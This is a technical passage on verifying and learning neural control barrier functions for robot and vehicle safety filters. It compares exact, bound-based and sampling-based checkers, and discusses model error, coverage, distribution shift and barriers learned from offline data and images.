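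In 2023, this method was a large advance on general-purpose solvers such as dReal and Z3, which exceeded time limits of three to six hours on most of the test networks. For a system with two state variables, the method checked a network with two layers of 512 neurons in about ten minutes. With three state variables, checking a network with two layers of 64 neurons took 3.3 hours. With six, checking a network with three layers of 32 neurons took 3.9 hours because the boundary crossed more than 200,000 regions.

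### SEEV and training with counterexamples

In *SEEV* (Synthesis with Efficient Exact Verification), Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) aimed to reduce the number of regions. Their checker takes one safe and one unsafe state, searches the line between them for a region that the boundary crosses, and then moves from region to region along the boundary. This avoids dividing the whole state space into boxes. At each step, the checker switches one neuron on or off and uses a linear program to test whether the boundary continues into the neighbouring region. It also tries simple sufficient conditions before solving the harder problems. For example, a hinge passes immediately if h doesn't fall there when the controller does nothing.

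They compared SEEV with the 2023 method.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | 2023 method | SEEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux benchmark, no input | 2 | 2 × 512 | 631 s | 3.3 s |
| Drone avoiding a tree | 3 | 1 × 128 | 207 s | 20.6 s |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 4 × 8 | 299 s | 60 s |
| Linear benchmark, no input | 8 | 4 × 16 | over 3 hours | 22 s |

The eight-variable system is easier to check than its size suggests. It is linear and has no input, so the checker never has to find a safe action. The spacecraft is the largest example with a choice of action, and its network has only 32 neurons.

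SEEV also adds a term to the training loss that penalizes differences in which neurons nearby boundary states activate. On the spacecraft network, the strongest setting reduced the number of boundary regions from more than 6,000 to 627, while the certified set still covered 98.6% of the region used for comparison. On one of the drone networks, the same setting reduced coverage by about 6%.

When h fails, the checker returns a counterexample of one of three kinds:

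- A *correctness counterexample* has h ≥ 0 but breaks the constraint, such as a certified state in which the drone has already hit the tree.
- A *hyperplane counterexample* lies on a flat piece of the boundary, and every permitted action there lowers h.
- A *hinge counterexample* lies where pieces meet, like the top of the diamond.

SEEV looks for counterexamples to correctness first because correctness takes the least computation to check. When it finds a counterexample, it adds it to the training data, trains the network further and checks the network again. The new sample makes the loss penalise an error it did not previously penalise, although correcting h at that point can create an error elsewhere.

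Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested this on the two systems without inputs, using four network sizes for each, three random starts per size and at most 50 passes through the data. Adding counterexamples raised the number of runs that produced a passing network from 1 to 12 out of 24, but one network size never succeeded.

### Proving a barrier wrong

A failed check may mean that h is invalid, or only that the checker couldn't prove it valid. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two outcomes in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*. They describe their method as the first that can prove a ReLU barrier wrong. This seems too strong, since anyone can confirm one of SEEV's correctness counterexamples by evaluating h and the constraint at that state. They also say that the 2023 conditions for staying in the set contain strict inequalities, which standard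 optimisers can't handle, so an implementation has to use a stricter condition that some valid functions fail.

Their own condition has no separate hinge check. For each region that contributes a full piece of the boundary, they require

w·f(x) ≥ 0

on the whole piece, including its edges. Here f(x) is the system's velocity, with any controller already built in. Since each state has only one velocity, the adjoining pieces all test the same motion at a hinge. With a free choice of action, this shortcut would fail, because each side of the diamond could pass by using a different u at the corner. The method therefore doesn't show whether a safety filter could find a safe action. It checks one fixed controller, so it can reject an h that another controller would make valid.

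If ten regions meet at a point, this method checks at most ten regions instead of 1,023 combinations.

An optimiser first searches for a boundary state where w·f(x) is negative. If it finds one, the certified set isn't invariant under that controller. If it finds none, a nonlinear system may still have such a state, because the optimiser may have stopped at a local minimum. The method then passes the problem to dReal, which can prove that no such state exists. dReal works with a numerical tolerance, so a violation it reports may not be real, and the result is then inconclusive. Ren and colleagues point out that the 2023 method's guarantee likewise requires the optimiser to find the global minimum.

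To check the constraint, the engineer tests the boundary of the certified set and one state from the unsafe set. Testing only the boundary would miss an obstacle lying entirely inside the certified set. If there are several separate obstacles, the engineer needs to test a state in each.

They report a definite verdict for all 24 networks they tested, on systems with two to six state variables, while the 2023 method verified only five. Their method was also faster in all but one of the cases where both finished. But the largest examples were slow. A network with two layers of 12 neurons took 8.6 hours with six state variables, and one with two layers of 96 neurons took 5.5 hours with three state variables. They didn't compare run times with SEEV, so these figures don't show which of the two newer methods is faster.

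### Bounding h over boxes

Exact enumeration relies on flat pieces, so it doesn't work for smooth activation functions such as tanh. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues use *branch and bound* instead. Their checker divides the state space into boxes and calculates a range for h, its gradient and the system's velocity in each box. It uses these ranges to calculate a lower bound on the margin in the barrier inequality. If the bound is at least zero, the whole box passes. Otherwise, the checker splits the box and checks the smaller boxes, down to a minimum size.

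The bounds are cautious because they treat related quantities as independent. Take h = gap − v²/8 at its edge, with the car braking fully at between 10 and 20 m/s. The closing gap changes h at the rate −v, and braking adds 5v/4, so h rises by at least 2.5 per second. But the bound combines the closing speed at 20 m/s with the braking term at 10 m/s, which gives −20 + 12.5 = −7.5. The box therefore fails, although h is valid throughout it. Splitting the box into four equal speed ranges raises the bounds to 0, 0.6, 1.3 and 1.9, so all four smaller boxes pass.

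This check is *sound*, meaning that it never accepts an invalid h if all the ranges are correct. It isn't *complete*, because a valid h can still fail at the smallest permitted box size. The method adds the centres of boxes that fail at this size to the training data as counterexamples, even though some may not be real violations. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues also fix α in advance and check the barrier inequality throughout the constraint set, instead of only at the boundary. This is stricter, but it ensures that a filter using that α always has a permitted action inside the certified set.

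For the pendulum, with two state variables and a network of 36 neurons, training and checking together took about 20 minutes. A solver-based alternative had not verified its network after 88 minutes. Generating a counterexample took 0.004 seconds, compared with 1.34 seconds for the solver. A larger network, with two layers of 256 neurons, was trained for a robot with four state variables and used as a safety filter during reinforcement learning. The robot had no collisions in training, but the paper reports no verification time for this network. The number of boxes needed can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

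Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, get tighter bounds on the gradient by using linear functions of the state instead of constants. In the car example, the closing speed and the braking term are both linear in v, so linear bounds would preserve the relation between them and give the correct minimum of 2.5 without splitting. For most systems, the checker still has to approximate products of the gradient and the dynamics, so it still needs some splitting. The method works with many activation functions and accounts for limits on the actions. Vertovec and colleagues report that it can verify larger networks than solver-based methods.

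### Testing random states

For systems too large for these methods, an engineer can test h on fresh random states. Suppose a fraction p of the states in the sampling distribution would fail. The chance that N independent samples all pass is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN). If all N do pass, she can therefore say with confidence 1 − δ that p is at most about

ln(1/δ)/N.

With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, this is 0.07%. The number of samples doesn't depend on the number of state variables or the size of the network, and the test needs no Lipschitz constant.

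However, a machine visits many states in one run. Over 1,000 steps, a risk of 0.07% per step can add up to 69%. This calculation assumes that each visited state follows the sampling distribution. A safety filter can make this assumption false because it intervenes near the edge of the certified set. A car whose driver keeps pressing the accelerator spends much of its time near that edge, while most random samples may lie far inside the set.

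Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, test whole runs, so they don't have to add up the risks of single steps. Their network estimates which states are safe and also supplies a controller. They draw random starting states from the claimed safe set, simulate a run of fixed length from each, and count the failures. The result bounds the fraction of starting states from which a run of that length would fail, but it doesn't cover longer runs.

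Their formula also allows for some failures. If k of the N runs fail, the bound ε is the smallest value for which

Σ C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ,

where i runs from 0 to k and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With no failures, this reduces to the simpler calculation above. With five failures among 10,000 runs and δ = 0.001, the bound rises from 0.07% to about 0.16%.

On a simulated problem with three cars and nine state variables, allowing failures increased the volume of the claimed safe set by about 45% and lowered the guaranteed fraction of safe starting states from 99.999% to 99.974%. That may be acceptable if a failure does little harm, but the larger set contains starting states that led to a collision in simulation, so an exact check would reject it.

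Lin and Bansal prove that a common form of *conformal prediction*, which calibrates a model's errors on held-out data, gives the same kind of guarantee. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares both approaches with a simple holdout test for estimating which states a system can reach. All three guarantees concern probability under the sampling distribution. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) warns that an estimate made with conformal prediction can cover most samples and still miss a separate, improbable part of the reachable set. For example, if each sampled state has a 0.01% chance of failing, 10,000 random tests have a 37% chance of finding no failures.

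The test states also have to be new. If the engineer finds a failure, adds it to the training data and tests the next network on the same states, the formula no longer applies. Even with new states each time, trying 20 networks gives her 20 chances to be misled. To keep the total risk at 0.001, she can divide δ by 20, which raises the bound for 10,000 passing samples to about 0.10%.

### The model, the limits and the constraint

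Even an exact proof holds only for the equations and limits that the engineer enters. "Exact" describes how the checker treats the network, and the model of the machine may still be inexact.

Ignoring the action limits makes the check much easier to pass. If g is constant and the actions are unlimited, a flat piece passes the invariance test unless the action has no effect on h there. In the car example, gap − v²/20 would pass at every moving boundary state, even though it accepts a gap of 20 m at 20 m/s, which requires braking at 10 m/s², twice what the car can do. Including the limits can take more computation. In the solver-based method of *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025), the limits required extra variables and increased the verification time.

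The stated constraint must also be correct. If the engineer's map omits a wall, the checker may certify states inside that wall as safe. A statistical check has the same limitation, because it tests each run against the stated constraint and usually relies on a simulator.

Another assumption is that the controller reacts continuously, which Wang, Knoedler and colleagues acknowledge a digital controller can't do. If the controller updates ten times per second, a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m between updates. An action that keeps h from falling at the start of this interval may not do so at the end, so the engineer needs a larger safety margin to account for the delay.

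A *model-error margin* extends the proof from one model to every model within a stated distance of it. To allow for a velocity error of up to Δ, the checker uses the correction ‖∇h‖·Δ from the fitting method of Lindemann and colleagues. On a linear piece of a ReLU network, ∇h is constant, so the checker raises the threshold by a fixed amount. At a hinge, it must also cover the case where the error could push the system into the neighbouring region. In a branch-and-bound check, the engineer can widen the range of velocities in each box.

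Suppose only the car's deceleration is uncertain, and can be up to 0.5 m/s² below the model's 5 m/s². Under full braking at the edge, gap − v²/10 can then decrease at a rate of v/10, so it fails the check. The more cautious gap − v²/8 passes because it still increases at a rate of at least v/8.

The result also depends on which part of the model the margin covers. If the engineer allows an error of 0.5 in the whole velocity vector, gap − v²/8 fails below about 2.3 m/s, because the margin then allows for the gap shrinking faster than the car is moving, which can't happen with a stationary obstacle. Limiting the error to the deceleration avoids this unnecessary caution.

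The engineer has to derive Δ from physics or estimate it from measurements, because the checker can't supply it. Conditions may also change after deployment. If Δ is too small, the checker can prove that h is valid for every model it checked even though none of them matches the real car's behavior.

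## Measuring how far the certified set reaches

A checker can prove that h is valid for a given model, but the proof doesn't show whether the certified set is large enough for the machine's work, or whether the machine will stay in the region the data came from. People often loosely call both questions "coverage", a term that simple calculations make more precise.

### Distance from a measurement

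With a Gaussian process, what matters is how far a setting lies from the nearest trials, compared with the kernel's length-scale. Take the bell-shaped kernel and a model that predicts a margin of zero, with a standard deviation of 1 m, before any trial. After one exact measurement, the formula that Fiedler and colleagues give for the uncertainty reduces to

σ = √(1 − e^(−r²)),

where r is the distance from the trial in length-scales. The last column below gives the margin that the trial would have to show to certify a setting at that distance, with β = 2 and a threshold of zero.

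| Distance (length-scales) | σ (m) | Margin needed (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 14.6 |

The trial removes only a fifth of the original uncertainty at one length-scale and about 1% at two. A margin of 14.6 m would also be almost 15 standard deviations above the prediction, so an engineer who measured it should doubt the model before using it to certify anything.

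More generally, a trial with margin y certifies settings within √(ln(1 + (y/β)²)) length-scales. Under this kernel, a function with norm B never exceeds B, and a correctly calculated β is at least B, so y/β is at most 1. A single trial therefore certifies at most √(ln 2), or about 0.83, length-scales in any direction. To certify settings farther away, the engineer has to run another trial near the edge of the certified set.

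Whether a setting lies between trials or beyond them also affects σ. With two exact trials one length-scale apart, σ is 0.17 m midway between them but 0.39 m half a length-scale beyond either one, although the nearest trial is equally close in both cases.

### Number of samples and share of the safe set

The number of samples needed for an ε-net grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, covering a cube that extends a distance r from its centre along each of d state variables takes (r/ε)^d samples. In the two-variable example by Robey and colleagues, ε was about 1/60, so covering the square from −1 to 1 would take 60² = 3,600 samples. With six state variables, as in their aircraft problem, the same spacing would take 60⁶, or about 47 billion. An expert who recorded 100 states per second without repeating any would need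 almost 15 years to collect that many.

Real demonstrations don't fill a six-dimensional cube, because tasks use only some combinations of position, speed and heading. Suppose the recorded states lie near a flat two-dimensional sheet within the cube. Then 3,600 samples can cover the sheet, but the region within ε of those samples is only about one part in 13 million of the cube's volume. Any disturbance that pushes the system more than ε off the sheet takes it out of the covered region.

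The planar example shows how small a valid certified set can be. The certified set is a ring with radii of 0.2333 and 0.4, and its area of 0.33 is about 8% of the square. The whole square is safe, so the method left about 92% of the safe states uncertified.

The percentage of safe states in the certified set can be a poor guide to whether the set is useful. The 8% was enough for the task, which was to follow a circle inside the ring. A set that contained 99% of the safe states could be useless if the missing 1% included the only doorway. Engineers also seldom know the true safe set, so they usually can't calculate the percentage. They can instead use logs of normal operation to measure how much of the time the machine spends inside the certified set.

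### Interpolation, extension and observed behaviour

Papers often use "generalises" for claims that need different evidence.

*Interpolation* concerns states between samples, as in the theorem by Robey and colleagues. The samples on either side of a state give some check on the assumed smoothness limit, because a large difference between neighbours would contradict it.

*Extension* certifies settings beyond the outermost sample, as SafeOpt does. It relies on the same kind of smoothness limit, but in a place where no measurement could yet have shown that limit to be wrong. This is why, in the earlier example where L was half its true value, the first step certified a whole stretch of unsafe settings. Even with a correct limit, extension can't cross an unsafe gap to reach a separate safe region.

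*Observed good behaviour* is evidence from tests in places where no theorem applies. The planar system of Robey and colleagues returned to the ring when it started outside it. Their theory covers this for starting points inside the covered region, because a controller that satisfies the barrier inequality there brings the system back towards the certified set. The system also returned from starting points further out, which the theory doesn't cover. Those runs are encouraging, but they support conclusions only about similar starting points.

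In another case, the learned barrier of Vishwakarma and colleagues avoided a wall that was absent in training. They describe it as robust to unsafe states that never appear in the expert data. The layout was new, but the inputs were less so, because the learner had trained on many occupied map cells. A transparent obstacle missing from the map would be a harder test. On the real car, neither version with the barrier score collided, but the one that reached the goal most often had an average closest distance to an obstacle of 0.19 m, compared with 0.50 m for the other. A collision count alone would not show this difference.

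### Changes that void a guarantee without warning

A certificate can become false while every number the engineer monitors stays the same. σ depends on where the trials were run, not on the margins measured there, so a surprising result moves the band but doesn't widen it unless the engineer refits the kernel. A barrier function likewise gives the same value for the same state, whatever has changed outside the model.

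Altered dynamics are the simplest case. If worn brakes can decelerate the car at only 4 m/s² instead of 5, it needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. At a gap of 40 m, h = gap − v²/10 is exactly zero, and the filter brakes fully, as it should, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Gentle braking earlier in the drive wouldn't have revealed the fault, because worn brakes can still deliver 2 m/s². The first sign is that h falls under full braking, and by then the car can no longer stop in time.

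If the barrier function h depends on position on a fixed map, a new obstacle invalidates the certificate. For example, h stays positive at a position where a van has just parked. A barrier that takes the measured gap as its input avoids this problem for any stationary obstacle the sensor detects.

That barrier still leaves out a state variable, the obstacle's speed. At 20 m/s with a gap of 60 m, h is 20, which is comfortably safe if the obstacle is parked. If the obstacle is another car approaching at 10 m/s, it travels 40 m in the four seconds the first car needs to stop, so the gap would have to be 80 m. Both situations have the same recorded state and the same h. If all the training data came from parked obstacles, it would contain no evidence that a variable was missing.

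Contact breaks the smoothness assumption. Suppose a robot arm lowers a tool towards a table while a sensor measures the force on the tool. At 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 mm above the surface, the force is zero, so the measured slope is zero too. If the table pushes back with 100 N for each millimetre of compression, aiming 1 mm too low produces 100 N. In a rigid collision, velocity changes almost instantly, and no realistic Lipschitz constant allows for that. Engineers can include such jumps if they already know the equations for them, as Lindemann and colleagues did for the walking robot, but they can't infer a jump from data recorded on one side of it.

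### How a filter changes the states it meets

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, point out that a safety filter changes the controller's actions by design, so installing one can take the machine to states that differ from those in its training data. This is a form of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used for training and the data encountered in use. For example, if the drivers in a log usually began braking 80 m before an obstacle, the log has few states near the edge of the safe set, where the filter intervenes most.

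A common remedy is to run the machine with the filter, label the new states as safe or unsafe, retrain, and repeat until the visited states stop changing. Standard statistical bounds then apply to the filter's error rate. On a real machine, however, this means collecting data with an unfinished filter. Tabbara and Sibai therefore consider *offline* learning, where the data set is fixed before training begins.

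Tabbara and Sibai's results show that an offline filter can make a machine less safe. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit, they tested five controllers trained by different methods. A cost below 1 counts as safe. The average cost was 1.49 without a filter and 2.34 with an ordinary learned barrier. For the controller that imitated all the recorded runs, the barrier raised the cost from 2.26 to 5.05. They suggest that the shift may be larger on this task than on a similar hopping task, where the same kind of filter lowered the average cost.

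### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

One response is to train the barrier so that the machine avoids unfamiliar states as well as dangerous ones. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, do this using only images and actions from safe demonstrations. Their method has four main steps:

1. Fit an imitation model that estimates how likely the demonstrator would be to take each action in each state.
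2. At each demonstrated state, draw random actions and pick out those with a likelihood below a chosen threshold.
3. Use a learned model of the dynamics to predict where each of these actions leads after one time step, and label the resulting states unsafe.
4. Train h to be positive on demonstrated states, negative on the states labelled unsafe, and consistent with the barrier inequality for the demonstrated actions.

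The demonstrations must not include any state from which failure is already inevitable. For a driving task, Castañeda and colleagues drove the simulated car themselves to ensure this.

They tested the filter on a robot seen from above and on a car with a forward-facing camera, with 20 simulated runs each. Both controllers ignored safety. One steered the robot straight toward its goal, and the other drove the car straight ahead along a corridor with four corners. The filter reduced the time the robot spent in collision or outside the room from 46.72% to 0.28%, and the time the car spent in collision from 81.00% to 1.56%.

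These are large improvements, but 1.56% of a 50-second run is still almost 0.8 seconds of contact with a wall. The percentage of time in contact also doesn't show how many runs included a collision, which matters more if even one collision is unacceptable.

Castañeda and colleagues compared the barrier with two filters that look only at the next action. One rejected actions that the demonstrator was unlikely to take. With its strictest threshold, the car still spent 8.78% of the time in collision, and the filter changed the controller's actions about 2.7 times as much as the barrier did, measured by the sum of squared changes. The other rejected actions for which several learned dynamics models gave different predictions, and hardly helped. The comparison is slightly biased in the barrier's favour, because both simpler filters let the original action through when none of 200 random alternatives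 passed. But it supports the idea behind the barrier, which is to avoid both unfamiliar next steps and states that lead to unfamiliar ones later.

They say that the method doesn't guarantee that the system stays in any particular set. Training encourages the barrier conditions only at a finite number of points, and the method doesn't limit what happens between them.

Dense data can also make these labels worse, even though more data should make a certificate more reliable. An action can be unlikely in one demonstration and still lead to a state that another demonstration passed through safely, so the same state gets both labels. Yang and Sibai found this on systems with few state variables, where the resulting barrier failed to recover the obstacle. With this method, their quadrotor collided in 65.7% of runs and reached the goal in 2.8%. Tabbara and Sibai saw the same problem in a two-dimensional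 navigation task, where a robot with a controller that steered it towards the goal collided in every run and never arrived.

### Using recordings that nobody has labelled

The part of a recording just before a crash is also hard to label, because the log doesn't show when the crash became inevitable. In *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) leave the last nine time steps before a crash unlabelled and fill in the labels during training.

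For each unlabelled state, a network proposes the action that leads to the safest familiar next state. The unlabelled state is labelled safe if h is positive at that next state and the next state passes a familiarity test, and unsafe otherwise. The test uses a second trained network that gives two scores, both of which must exceed their cut-offs (0.1 and 0.9). Without this test, an overestimate of h at an unfamiliar state could cause the state before it to be labelled safe, and that label would become training data for the next round. This labelling starts only after a tenth of the training is complete.

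At run time, the controller samples actions and removes those that lead to unsafe or unfamiliar states. It then chooses the remaining action that makes the most progress. If no actions remain, the algorithm returns an error, so the machine needs a fallback policy.

The barrier was trained on 40 minutes of manual driving around pedestrians, about 25 of them from failed runs, and tested on a wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.22 m/s.

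| Controller | Successful runs out of 30 | Closest distance to an obstacle (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier by Yu and colleagues | 28 | 0.578 |
| Ordinary learned barrier | 14 | 0.610 |
| Repulsion from obstacles | 24 | 0.668 |
| Standard planner, ROS 1 | 24 | 0.697 |
| Standard planner, ROS 2 | 26 | 0.677 |

Yu and colleagues' method clearly beat the ordinary learned barrier, though the familiarity test probably explains only part of the difference. The ordinary barrier also had to satisfy the inequality for every recorded safe action, including needlessly cautious ones, while theirs had to do so only for the safest one. Their method beat the best standard planner by only two runs out of 30, which could easily be chance. Their robot also passed closer to people in successful runs, the only runs the distances cover.

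Both failures happened when a pedestrian moved in a way that the training data didn't include. The familiarity test can't prevent this because it only keeps the robot from taking actions that lead somewhere unfamiliar, and the robot doesn't control how pedestrians move.

### What conservatism costs

Tabbara and Sibai avoid fixed "unsafe" labels for unfamiliar states. They start with recordings in which each state already has a safe or unsafe label, and add a penalty for high values of h at states that the machine could reach but that the recordings may not contain. At each safe recorded state, they draw random actions, predict the next states x′ with a learned model, and add

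T·ln Σ exp(h(x′)/T)

to the training loss. This is a smooth version of the maximum, and the smaller the constant T, the closer it comes to the true one. If three predicted states have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0 and T is 1, about 72% of the downward push falls on the highest. The penalty also lowers h at familiar states, but there the other parts of the loss push it back up. At unfamiliar states nothing opposes the penalty, so h falls.

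In the two-dimensional navigation task, where recorded runs lay close together, the ordinary and conservative barriers performed almost equally well. With either one, the robot avoided every collision and reached the goal in over 90% of runs. The results differed when the robot had to work from images. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs that reached the goal, followed by the percentage with at least one collision.

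| Controller | No filter | Ordinary barrier | Conservative barrier | In-distribution barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates all recorded runs | 98 / 36 | 68 / 6 | 86 / 0 | 96 / 14 |
| Imitates only safe runs | 92 / 22 | 78 / 16 | 94 / 0 | 98 / 10 |
| Heads for the goal | not reported | 34 / 20 | 58 / 4 | 94 / 80 |

For the controller that imitated all the runs, the conservative barrier improved task performance as well as safety, if performance is measured by how many runs reached the goal without a collision. With the barrier, 86% did. Without a filter, at most 64% did, since 36% of the runs had a collision. The reported success rate was 12 percentage points lower with the barrier, but a run could count as a success even if the robot hit something on the way, as the 94% and 80% in the last row show.

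The drawback is clearer for the controller that heads for the goal, which reached it in only 58% of runs with the conservative barrier and still collided in 4%. The zeros in the other rows are also uncertain, because fifty runs without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of almost 6%.

On Swimmer, the conservative barrier lowered the average cost from 1.49 to 0.59 and the average reward only from 0.32 to 0.30, but one of the five controllers stayed above the safety limit, with a cost of 1.40. FISOR, a method that learns a cautious controller directly from the recordings, had a cost of 0.01 and a reward of −0.08. The conservative barrier combined with a controller that imitated only safe runs had a cost of 0.03 and a reward of 0.45, so most of FISOR's extra caution added very little safety on this task.

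Labelling whole regions unsafe can also keep a robot from completing its task. In Yang and Sibai's comparison, the point robot reached the goal in only 9.8% of runs with ROCBF, which relabels the outermost expert states as unsafe. Their own method marked the empty space far from the obstacle as unsafe, because the expert's runs all passed close to the obstacle. This did less harm, since the robot's tasks rarely took it there, but a new task in the open space would have been blocked unnecessarily.

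Tabbara and Sibai's method doesn't formally guarantee that the system will stay safe or near the data. The penalty size and T also need tuning before the barrier reliably rejects unfamiliar states. A user can check whether it rejects them on a two-dimensional plot, but this is harder for the hopping robot, which has 11 state variables.

### Barriers learned from images

For tasks such as picking up an open bag without spilling its contents, nobody has a short list of state variables. Researchers therefore train a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a *latent state*, and predicts how an action will change that state. They then learn the barrier as a function of the latent state.

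*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) considers latent states with 512 or more numbers. With 512, an ε-net would need 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, samples even if ε were a quarter of the region's width, which is far too many to collect. Castañeda and colleagues used only three numbers for their robot seen from above. A spacing of 1/60 of the region's width would then take 216,000 samples, fewer than the 500,000 images they recorded. But those images came from random movements, so they may not be evenly spread, and a distance between latent states has no fixed meaning in metres.

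Nakamura and colleagues set out to replace filters that switch abruptly to a backup policy. In the bag task, such a filter prevented spills but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. A smoother filter would allow any action whose safety value is at least a fixed fraction of the best value available. If the best value is 0.5 and the fraction is 0.9, an action needs a value of at least 0.45.

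This works only if the values differ between actions. People label images as "failed" or "not failed", and a classifier trained on such labels jumps from one value to the other at the edge of failure, so almost every action scores about the same until just before failure. Nakamura and colleagues therefore add a training penalty on steep slopes, which gives a gradual margin from the same yes-or-no labels. In their example with a simple car model, the filter based on a gradual margin rated about half of the sampled actions as less safe, while the classifier-based filter rated nearly all of them as similarly safe.

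They support this with a smoothness bound:

L_h ≤ L_margin · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_F)}.

L_h and L_margin are the Lipschitz constants of the learned safety value and of the margin. L_F limits how much the dynamics can magnify a difference between two states in one step. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, sets how much later steps count. The bound holds only if γL_F is less than 1, so with γ = 0.99 it requires the dynamics to magnify differences by at most about 1% per step. A 1 m pendulum balanced upright and observed every 0.05 seconds magnifies them by about 17%, so the bound wouldn't apply.

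Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a smooth barrier requires a smooth margin. Their bound proves only that a smooth margin is enough, since an upper limit on L_h still allows a steep margin to produce a smooth barrier. The bound also assumes a perfectly known state and no randomness. The training penalty encourages gentle slopes but doesn't enforce a known L_margin, so an engineer can't use the bound to calculate how far a certificate reaches from a labelled image.

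Nakamura and colleagues also handle unfamiliar actions differently from the conservative methods. Earlier latent filters learned safety values mostly from the actions of a backup policy, which might never grasp the bag. The filter then had to evaluate the task policy's grasping actions, which were rare in its training data. Nakamura and colleagues train on actions from both policies, so the data covers more of the actions the filter has to evaluate. On a real robot arm, this and the smoother margin together raised the share of runs that completed the task safely from 38% with the switching filter to 80%. But the added training takes place inside the world model, so it can't correct the values of actions whose effects the world model predicts wrongly.
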